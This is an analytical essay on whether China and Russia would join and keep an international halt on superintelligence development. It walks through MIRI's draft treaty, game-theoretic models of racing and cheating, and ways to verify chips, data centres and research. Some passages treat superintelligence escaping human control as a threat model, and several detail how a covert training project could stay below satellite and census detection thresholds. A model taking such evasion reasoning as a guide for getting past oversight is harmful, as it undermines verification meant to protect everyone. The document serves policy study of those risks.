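# Whether China and Russia would comply with a halt on superintelligence, and the role of state cyber operations

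## What would a halt on superintelligence ask of a state?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several large AI companies say they want to. Some researchers think the attempt could end in human extinction, because developers do not know how to make such a system pursue the goals they intend. Those researchers want an international halt, in which states agree to stop any AI development that advances towards superintelligence while existing AI stays in use. The United States could not bring this about alone. China and Russia, its two main rivals, would have to join or at least not wreck it, and both have capable state hackers who could help police a halt or help break it.

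Developers train a modern AI model by having computers adjust a huge set of numbers, often hundreds of billions or more, until the model performs well. These numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Training compute is the amount of calculation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round faster.

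A halt also differs from pacing, which slows frontier development so that safeguards can keep up. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, urged pacing in September 2026. Pacing only delays when everyone gets more powerful systems, while a halt keeps everyone from building them until the parties agree that it is safe, which could take decades.

### What Washington now means by the word

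Since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general. President Trump called for the change in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which made the change. The order's definition clause, which Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes in full, refers to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that humans set, so it would include a program that recommends films. The president's science adviser has 60 days from the order to propose a new legal definition, so the US meaning may change again.

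Trump's use of "Super Intelligence" to mean AI invites confusion with the researchers' term, as Tom's Hardware warned in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Beijing's foreign ministry has said that it "attaches importance" to Trump's wording, as CNA reported in *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that Washington announced with Beijing that same month is therefore a dialogue about AI, not a negotiation about a halt.

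### The MIRI draft

The most detailed proposal for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group which believes that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely be a catastrophe. In November 2025 its governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a treaty text of fifteen articles with commentary. No government has taken it up, and the team concedes that as of mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. The proposal is still useful here because a state's willingness to comply depends on the details of a halt, which the treaty text sets out.

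The draft defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so the draft presumes, without requiring proof of intent, that anyone who trains AI beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

The limits rest on training compute.

| Size of the training run | What the draft requires | For scale |
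|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Nothing | About a week's work for 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | A report beforehand with code and data, use of approved techniques only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site | The same 16 chips would need about two years to reach the top of this band |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | A ban | DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 |
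| Further training of models older than the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | A ban | Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025 |

By 2025 companies had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. That is ten times the draft's ceiling of 10^24 (a million billion billion operations). The owners could keep running these models but could not train successors on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody can tell before training what a model will be able to do. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) compared the present course to driving towards a cliff edge in fog.

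A cap on compute would not hold for long by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 10^22 in a little over four years (3^4.2 is roughly 100), and anyone could train it without telling anyone. A single discovery can reduce the requirement faster. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold.

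The draft also restricts research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across scattered computers, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. States would ban some of this work outright and monitor the rest. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays unrestricted as long as it does not advance general AI abilities. This is a lot to ask of any country with an AI industry, and Scher calls verifying compliance one of the plan's weak points.

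Each state would also have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared facility open to inspection. Owners would retain ownership of their chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards, and sales to countries outside the agreement would face a presumption of denial. The limit on cluster size supports the compute ceiling, because a group that stays under 16 chips could do small training runs unobserved but would need two years of continuous training to reach the ceiling.

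This assumes that the danger lies in training new models. Scher and colleagues judged that, as of August 2025, existing AIs did not obviously seem able to advance research towards superintelligence merely by running. Once they can, a halt will have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. Their judgement is more than a year old, and they expected delay to make a halt harder.

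### Who decides, and what happens to a violator

An Executive Council would run the agreement and decide by consensus. The United States and China would be its first and possibly only members. A technical body under the council would set standards and coordinate inspections. In an emergency, it could tighten thresholds for thirty days, after which the council would have to approve the change. Either council member could veto the technical body's actions.

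A state that suspects another of breaking the halt asks it for an explanation, which is due within five days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the first state can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspect site. The accused state must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's call. The council can then demand closer monitoring or the surrender of hardware, and it can call for sanctions. The next step is what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyber operations to sabotage an AI project, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on the facilities. The other parties promise not to treat a measured action of this kind as aggression or retaliate against it.

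A challenge inspection needs consensus in the council, so China could block an inspection in China, and the United States could block one in the United States. The two founders would then have to rely on their own intelligence gathering, which the draft explicitly protects and which includes cyber means, and on the right of any single party to take Protective Actions on credible evidence. The final guarantee of compliance between them is therefore the threat that one would sabotage or bomb the other's data centres.

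The precedents do not settle whether such a threat would work on a great power. Scher and colleagues cite Iraq in the 1990s and Iran. In Iran, the United States and Israel reportedly wrecked many uranium centrifuges in a cyber operation, and both countries bombed nuclear sites in June 2025. Unlike China and Russia, neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons.

### The price, by the authors' own account

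Scher and colleagues acknowledge several downsides to a halt. The world would forgo the benefits of more capable AI, and the United States would give up its lead. Verification could leak sensitive information. Industry and financial markets would take losses. Governments would also gain powers over chips and researchers that they could abuse, although Scher and colleagues consider the present path worse on this count, since it could leave superintelligence under the control of between one and ten people.

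These demands fall unevenly. The United States would give up its lead, while China would see its rival stop. That lead is not enormous; by one estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States stopped alone. Both countries would have to expose secrets. A developer in the monitored band would have to show its code and give supervised access to its training data, American and Chinese officials could interview each other's researchers, and some organisations would have foreign auditors on site. Military data centres would be treated more leniently but would not be exempt.

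Scher compared the AI industry with the industry for ozone-depleting chemicals, which states phased out under the Montreal Protocol. He guessed, with wide error bars, that the AI industry is about thirty times as large. The protocol is a favourite example of successful global regulation, but it required states to give up far less economically.

### Why China is a founder and Russia is not

The draft makes China a founding party because the United States and China are home to most frontier AI development, so no halt can work without both. A small council can also change the rules quickly. Other countries would join later, encouraged by the right to own and buy AI chips under supervision and, if necessary, by sanctions. Scher and colleagues believe that a determined coalition led by the two countries could either bring in every other potential developer or suppress its work. This is a judgement,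 and they don't include a case study of how it would apply to a country like Russia. They accept that the permanent members of the UN Security Council, including Russia, will join only if it suits their security and economic interests, and they leave open whether more states might get seats on the small council.

An earlier version would have given Russia better terms. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reserved seats on a fifteen-member council for all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including Russia. The council would decide most matters, including challenge inspections, by majority, so no state could block an inspection on its own soil. The treaty's international agency would keep what it learned about declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation.

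The November 2025 text reverses each of these points. Russia has no seat at the start. The technical body passes everything it learns, unfiltered, to Washington and Beijing. A Russian laboratory that wanted to train a mid-sized model would need written consent from two on-site inspectors, one American and one Chinese. The revision improves China's position by giving it a veto, but it makes the document much harder for Russia to sign.

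### Four things that "comply" can mean

To comply with a halt, a state would have to sign the agreement, carry out its terms at home, not cheat in secret, and not openly withdraw. A government could do some of these and not others, so a single yes or no for China or Russia would leave out most of what matters.

How much a state gives up by signing depends on the document. Scher and colleagues outline a staged path that starts with a joint US-Chinese declaration, including a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Next come secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, and only then binding limits. A state could sign the early documents with no intention of accepting a halt.

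To carry out the terms of a halt at home, a state would have to pass laws restricting its own leading companies, punish researchers who continue the banned work, and find the chips. A government acting in good faith can still fail at this because firms hide hardware or officials do the job badly.

Cheating in secret is a deliberate state policy. The state stays in the agreement, opens its declared sites to inspectors, and runs a hidden project elsewhere. Scher and colleagues say the two main threats to the agreement are countries that never joined and covert state-backed efforts inside member countries.

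The draft lets a state withdraw openly, with twelve months' notice, if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The danger is breakout, a rush towards superintelligence by a state that had been keeping to the halt. The paper proposing the draft acknowledges that breakout could be quick, because AI chips would still exist. A departing state must therefore first hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under the council's supervision. But a state that has decided on breakout has little reason to surrender its chips. North Korea, as the paper notes, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme under UN sanctions. If a departing state refuses to comply, the others must again rely on sanctions, sabotage or force.

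## When does a state gain by breaking a halt?

Suppose the United States and China have both joined a halt, and one of them is considering restarting in secret. Whether restarting would benefit that state depends on what it would gain from having superintelligence alone, what it would lose in a catastrophe, and how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. A two-state model with illustrative numbers shows how these factors combine.

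### The basic calculation

Each state either keeps the halt or races. If both keep it, each gets 0. If one state builds superintelligence alone and stays in control of it, that state gains W = 1 and its rival loses S = 1. If at least one state races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe, in which nobody controls the superintelligence and each state loses D = 9.

A state that breaks a halt while its rival keeps it gains W with probability 1 − p and loses D with probability p. Breaking the halt therefore pays if

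(1 − p)W > pD

A leader gains on average by breaking a halt only if p, the probability of catastrophe, is below W/(W + D), where W is the value of victory and D is the harm of catastrophe. With W = 1 and D = 9, that threshold is 10%. It falls to 1% for a leader who considers catastrophe 99 times as bad as victory is good.

We assume that if both states race, each has an even chance of winning. The possible gain and loss then cancel out, leaving only the expected harm from catastrophe. We also assume, for now, that two racers are no more dangerous than one.

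| What the two states do | Payoff to the first state | If p = 5% | If p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first state races | (1 − p) − 9p | 0.5 | −1 |
| Only the rival races | −(1 − p) − 9p | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| Both race | −9p | −0.45 | −1.8 |

At 5%, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 0.5 instead of 0 if the rival halts, and −0.45 instead of −1.4 if the rival races. But if both race, each gets −0.45 when it could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a thought experiment that RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) traces to that American think tank in the 1950s. Each of two captured criminals does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if both stayed silent. Promises alone cannot sustain a halt here, because each side gains by breaking its promise even if it fully trusts the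 other.

At 20%, a state loses by breaking a halt that its rival is keeping. If the rival races, though, the state does better by racing too, since it faces the catastrophe either way and might at least win. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. Babic and Wong (2026) explain in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a rabbit alone. The situation is stable when everyone hunts the stag and also when everyone chases rabbits.

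In this model, a state should keep the halt if it puts the chance that its rival will do the same above (1 − p)/9p. This threshold is 81% when p is 12%, 44% when p is 20%, and 11% when p is 50%. So if both governments put the risk at 12%, just above the 10% line, a one-in-five doubt about the other side gives each a reason to break a halt that both want.

### If a second racer adds danger

If either every superintelligence built by present methods would escape control or none would, two projects are no more dangerous than one, and a state gains no safety by holding back while a rival builds. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) compares this to two neighbours who both like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, a single candle would burn the whole house down, so if one neighbour lights candles anyway, the other may as well light some too.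 Conitzer finds this outcome crazy but stable, and suggests that people could drift into it by habit if they had always burned small candles without harm and then one day the shops sold only big ones.

Conitzer also works through the opposite case, in which the risks add up. Each party gains 1 from its own project and nothing from the other's, and every project adds expected damage r to both. At r = 3/4 this is a prisoner's dilemma. At r = 3/2 each party is better off refraining whatever the other does. At r = 1/4 both gain by going ahead, so a halt would leave both worse off. No value of r produces an assurance game. Nor is there one in the two-state illustration if a second racer doubles the risk, because a state then races below 10% and stays out above 10%, whatever its rival does. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between his two cases.

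A second racer could also more than double the risk, for example because both sides cut safety work to stay ahead. If p = 5% with one racer, a state that stays out while its rival races expects −1.4. If it joins, it expects −9 times the risk with two racers. Staying out is therefore better once that risk exceeds 1.4/9, or about 16%.

This does not secure the halt, because racing alone is still worth 0.5 and each state would like to race while the other gives way. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards a crash and the one who swerves loses. Babic and Wong don't think AI competition resembles it. But if it did, a state might break the halt early and visibly, expecting its rival to be cautious.

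### The chance of detection

So far we have assumed that a cheating state is never caught. But the other side might detect the secret project before it succeeds or ends in catastrophe, and detection might stop the project and bring a penalty. At p = 5%, a successful secret project is worth 0.5. If the penalty is also 0.5, a state no longer gains by cheating once the chance of such detection exceeds one half. Doubling the penalty lowers that threshold to one third. With no penalty, a state that is caught is back where it started, so even very good inspectors would give it no reason not to try.

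Inspectors have to be better at detecting cheating when a government fears catastrophe less. At the same penalty of 0.5, a government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% will cheat unless the chance of detection is above 64%. For a government that puts the risk at 8%, a 29% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. The chance of detection that inspectors could achieve depends on how long detection takes, and the penalty could range from sanctions to sabotage.

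Open breakout differs because the rival can restart too, so the state that leaves gets a head start but no guarantee of winning. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore treats an agreement's stability as depending largely on how much defecting first raises a state's chance of winning. In the illustration, if the restarted race carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, breakout beats the halt only if the head start gives the defector more than a 74% chance of winning. A rival that keeps chips and staff ready can shorten that head start, but the same readiness makes it easier for the rival to break out itself.

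### Would a state that understood the danger defect?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think states are tempted to defect because they don't understand the danger. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built any time soon would kill everyone, including its builders. In their view, a government that understood this would have no reason to rush ahead, and would want to sign a treaty and help enforce it because its leaders do not want to die. They point out that North Korea built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but has never used them on its enemies.

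They suggest that people who expect defection imagine leaders who see a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They accept that some state might believe those are the odds, and that some state might be reckless enough to take that bet. In response, they propose a coalition of great powers that treats any attempt at superintelligence as a threat to its members' lives and is ready to use force.

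The conclusion follows from the premise. If p is 95%, breaking a halt has an expected value of −8.5 in the illustration, and the trust a state needs in its rival falls below 1%. Cheating becomes unattractive even when the risk is far below certain death.

A leader who believes the 95/5 odds gains 0.5 by cheating, and he need not be reckless by his own standards to do it. Cheating is a bad bet only if he thinks catastrophe is more than 19 times as bad as victory is good. Many people would consider human extinction far worse than that. A leader who expects to lose a war or his own position without superintelligence might not, since he has less to lose.

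The North Korean example also supports Yudkowsky and Soares's case less than it seems to. Pyongyang refrains from using its weapons because everyone agrees that using them would bring destruction, but it built them because it thought it could survive building them. Yudkowsky and Soares think that building superintelligence would itself be fatal, and people disagree about whether that is true.

Experts disagree too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction or permanent loss of control. The 10% threshold in the illustration comes from an arbitrary choice of D, so its match with the survey figure means little. But governments that take expert advice could easily disagree about whether the risk exceeds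 their own thresholds.

Suppose one government puts the risk, p, at 5% and the other puts it at 30%. The more worried government doesn't want to cheat, but it knows that its rival would gain by cheating. If it expects the rival to race, its best reply is to race too, unless a second racer would add a lot of risk. One optimistic government can therefore be enough to undo the halt. Two governments that both put the risk at 30% could also end up racing out of mistrust, because neither can observe what the other believes, and a state planning to cheat would also claim to be terrified of superintelligence. It therefore matters a great deal what Chinese leaders believe about the risk and whether Washington can tell what they believe.

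### Formal models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents one of the earliest formal models of an AI race. Each team has a level of skill between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams.

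The model then reaches an equilibrium where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. If teams don't know anyone's skill, including their own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), where n is the number of teams and e is their enmity, or zero if that figure is negative. More teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely. With μ = 2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, the risk is zero for two teams, because both take full precautions, and 60% for five.

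Surprisingly, the risk of disaster rises as the two teams learn more about their positions. If each team knows its own skill, the risk rises from zero to 33%. If they also know each other's, it rises to 42%, because a leader who sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay in front. Halving the enmity between the teams lowers the 42% to about 23%. Inspections under a halt would show each side how close the other is, so if the halt later collapsed, the race might be more reckless than if there had been no inspections.

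The model is seriously limited as evidence about a halt because every team in it has to race and can only choose how carefully to do so. It can explain why racers cut corners, but it can't show whether they would agree to stop.

In a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose between racing and pausing. A catastrophe can be worse than defeat, and they assume that racing carries a 15% risk of one, based on surveys of experts. They then ask how bad a catastrophe must be, compared with the benefit of winning safely, before a pause is in a state's interest.

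Their formulas give specific thresholds for two evenly matched states when the winner takes everything and there is little doubt about what building superintelligence requires. If catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both states race. If it is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses if it trusts the other to pause, which is again an assurance game. Above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

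A gap in capability makes the leading state more willing to pause than the state behind. If one state's lead would win it an evenly run contest 73% of the time, it will match a pause once catastrophe is 0.4 times as bad as victory is good. The state behind will match one only once catastrophe is 2.8 times as bad. If the gap is wider still, there can be a stable outcome in which the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. On this account, China, as the follower, would be harder to hold to a pause than the United States.

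These thresholds are too favourable to a halt, though. In the formulas, a state that pauses can still win, only more slowly and with perfect safety. This is closer to very careful pacing than to a halt, which is why the leader loses so little by pausing. A real halt would prevent the leader from winning at all. If mutual restraint is worth 0 and racing carries a 15% risk, then by the calculation at the start of this section, catastrophe must be 5.7 times as bad as victory is good, not 1.6, for a halt to be the better choice.

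Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see the danger. They cite open letters, the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety, new government safety institutes and President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend is less steady than they suggest. They leave the case where two governments disagree about the danger to future work, though it may be the most realistic one.

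RAND researchers have also built models. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) accounts for what states gain from AI along the way and when they expect the decisive systems to arrive. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding existential risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

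### The case for racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but sets out the best case for it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. The case for racing rests on four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first can dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who that is, and that some rival is racing or soon will be.

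Supporters add that AGI could cure diseases and make everyone richer, so delay would harm people. They also think that safety research needs advanced systems, both to study and to use as researchers, in which case a slower pace would not improve safety much. And if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, a small lead could become an enormous one. Some also doubt that a halt is possible. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes one advocate who considers any treaty almost impossible to enforce and sees "no pause button".

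A state that is far ahead has an extra reason to race. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent at mile zero, should run, but two runners who start together should agree to cancel the race. In the two-state illustration, a state prefers an open race to a halt at p = 5% if its chance of winning is above 74%. At p = 10% or more, no lead is large enough to make it prefer the race.

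Goldstein and Salib conclude that the closer China gets to the United States in AI, the more sense a truce makes for Washington, though their truce is a joint US-Chinese laboratory that keeps developing AI, not a halt. The state that is behind would probably lose an open race, so it has more reason than the leader to want a halt. But once the leader has stopped, a successful secret project would be worth as much to the follower as to the leader. China could therefore be more eager than the United States to sign a halt and no less tempted to break it.

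### The case against racing

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the main assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. Suppose, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence would overwhelm a superpower's armed forces, and that states are well informed and put survival first. A rival would then have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. If the system escaped control, it would also threaten the state that built it. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would hold so much power at home that democracy would probably not survive.

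Larger stakes alone don't determine whether a state gains by breaking a halt. If victory becomes twice as good and catastrophe twice as bad, the break-even probability stays at 10%. It matters more that a larger prize may come with a higher p. Katzke and Futerman say that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when the risk of losing control is highest. If they are right, a government can't consistently expect both a huge prize and a tiny risk. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which states would prefer to refrain if they could verify each other's restraint.

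Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by changing the payoffs one step at a time. Only the order of the numbers matters.

| After each step | Both refrain | Race alone | Both race | Refrain alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Doubting that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Racing alone brings no extra gain |
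| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Assurance game |

The dangers they count include loss of control, misuse by whoever controls AGI, preventive war, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Political and social responses to such dangers take time, which a race doesn't allow. Much safety research also loses its value if nobody can stop when a test reveals a problem. All this makes the outcome worse when both states race, but it doesn't make racing alone less attractive, so the game remains a prisoner's dilemma.

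Whether the winner could dominate matters more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think domination might require a very large lead, and that rivals could prevent such a lead by stealing the leader's models or sabotaging its data centres, though they admit these considerations are not conclusive. The last step, which produces the assurance game, raises the value of mutual restraint because cooperation and deterrence would supposedly reduce the risks. A government that doubts whether cooperation can work has no reason to accept this step.

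They take no position on what a state should do if its rival will race regardless. In the two-state illustration, such a state should race at any value of p unless the second project adds a lot of risk. Much of the case for racing therefore depends on the assumption that the rival cannot be stopped. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject that assumption, arguing that a rival is less likely to race if the state holds back, and that racing can cause the race the state fears. They saw no real race to AGI in 2025, because governments were investing little in frontier systems and talent still moved freely between countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) likewise finds that only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. Even if Beijing is not racing now, its incentives would change once a halt had stopped its rival, and the halt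 would then depend on whether Washington could detect a secret project in time.

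## Could cheating be detected in time?

A warning helps only if it arrives while the other side can still respond. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), a method of checking should therefore be very likely to expose a violation, and should do so before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. Under a halt, governments would want to check existing AI chips, new chips, large data centres, what the monitored chips are doing, and research. The available methods look strong for new chips and large data centres, but weak for small clusters and research ideas.

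### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. Only ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored building. If tracking failed, governments could shut down the few factories involved. Koopmanschap and Barten also think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would have to be too large and complex. They assess only what is technically possible, though, not whether a state would let the inspectors in.

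Existing chips are harder to find. Epoch AI, a research group, counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Even when Epoch knows who owns the chips, it often doesn't know where they are. Its catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the total. Epoch works from public sources and looks only for large sites, so governments, which have legal powers and spies, should do better.

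*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* expects a census of chips to achieve very high coverage, since a few multinational companies own most of them. But a census could hardly prove that no secret government data centre exists, because a government can press companies to falsify their records. A small gap can also hide a lot of chips, and as Scher and colleagues point out, the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. The AI Futures Project, a research group, has proposed a US-Chinese agreement called Plan A, which would track 98.5% of chips, according to the summary in *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). The remaining 1.5% of today's stock would be about 300,000 chips.

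Satellites can find some of what a census misses. They reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. Below that size, a data centre starts to look like any other building. The MIRI draft limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100s, about 600 times fewer. At the speeds the draft assumes, 10,000 H100s would reach its ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day, and could complete a run a hundred times larger in about four months. A project could therefore far exceed both limits while remaining too small for satellites to find reliably.

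Infrared images, electricity data and suppliers' records can narrow the search for secret data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) acknowledges that these methods would work poorly against well-hidden sites and training spread over many small clusters. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey for MIRI, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend concentrating on chips and their supply chain instead of trying to find secret data centres. If that works, hidden stocks of chips could not grow after the halt begins, so governments would need to search for them only once, at the start.

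### Checking what monitored chips do

Inspectors could immediately start visiting each declared data centre, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none are removed. It is harder to tell whether the chips are running an existing model, which a halt allows, or training a new one.

Inspectors could rerun a sample of a data centre's declared work and compare the results, but both governments would first need a computing facility that they trust not to leak secrets. Inspectors could also measure power use, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would work well against a state trying to disguise its activity. A more promising idea is to limit how much data can flow between groups of chips, because training a large model across groups requires far more traffic between them than answering a user's question does.

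Scher and Thiergart estimate that the vast majority of the methods they survey need years of research and development. They argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Koopmanschap and Barten offer a cruder fallback, in which inspectors switch off any chips whose activity they can't verify and check that the chips stay off. This would be reliable, but it would take away existing AI services that a halt is supposed to preserve, so governments would be reluctant to do it on a large scale.

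AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic. AI companies already log their experiments, and most record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so inspectors could learn a lot about a company from its existing records. This would make it difficult for a company to cheat without its government knowing, but it would do much less to expose a government that runs a second project elsewhere. Amodo develops verification technology, and its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* calls for an independent team to attack proposed systems and publish the results, including the failures. Until somebody does that, nobody knows how well these systems would withstand a capable state.

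### Relying on people

A secret project needs staff, and some of them may talk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts whistleblowers at the top of its list of ways to uncover covert projects. It suggests secure reporting channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and large rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, gives whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

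Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows at chemical plants. The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, which cannot refuse. No member has ever demanded one. This reluctance to accuse other states is discouraging, because the MIRI draft relies on a similar kind of inspection.

Intelligence agencies would look for unexplained construction, front companies, unusual hiring, and prominent researchers who suddenly change their habits, and they would also use hacking. Such agencies have helped international inspectors identify undeclared nuclear sites. AI research leaves less evidence than a weapons programme, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. But perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance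 frontier AI, few enough for a large agency to watch many of them.

### How early is early enough?

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long a leader would have to detect cheating by a follower after both have paused. The follower is six months behind. If it restarts in secret while the leader stays paused, it needs 12 months to catch up, so the leader has 12 months to find out and respond. These starting figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements.

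Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower initially gets 81% of its progress by absorbing what the leader already knows, and there is less left to absorb as the gap closes. If both sources of progress run at steady rates, the catch-up time is ln(1 + u)/δ, where δ is the share of the gap that absorption closes each month and u is the initial ratio of absorbed progress to the follower's own progress. With u at 3.9, catching up takes twice as long as the original lead. Slowing either source gives the leader more time. For example, halving the rate of absorption raises the catch-up time to 14.9 months. A leader that slows down without halting will still eventually lose its lead if it progresses more slowly than the follower does through its own research.

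Gan then asks why either country would cheat on an agreement that benefits both. In his example, survival is worth 1 to each country and control over the future is worth 4, split equally unless one country wins outright. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a country's payoff, and developing AI subtracts 0.8.

| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
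|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| A country advances and its rival never responds | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| A country waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, since advancing alone is worth 3.2 and a joint pause only 2.5. A country that discovers the cheating in time will restart its own programme, because 1.0 is better than 0.6, and the cheat then also gets 1.0. At these values, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32%.

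A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring to achieve that 32%. If inspectors detect an ongoing violation at an average rate of m times a month, m must be at least 0.383 divided by the window in months. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 times m, and neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from having a pause instead of a race. That limits m to 1.5/27, or 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

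The time available to detect cheating shrinks as the pause goes on, even if nobody cheats. Gan assumes that the world's computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret project that starts later has more computing power and catches up faster.

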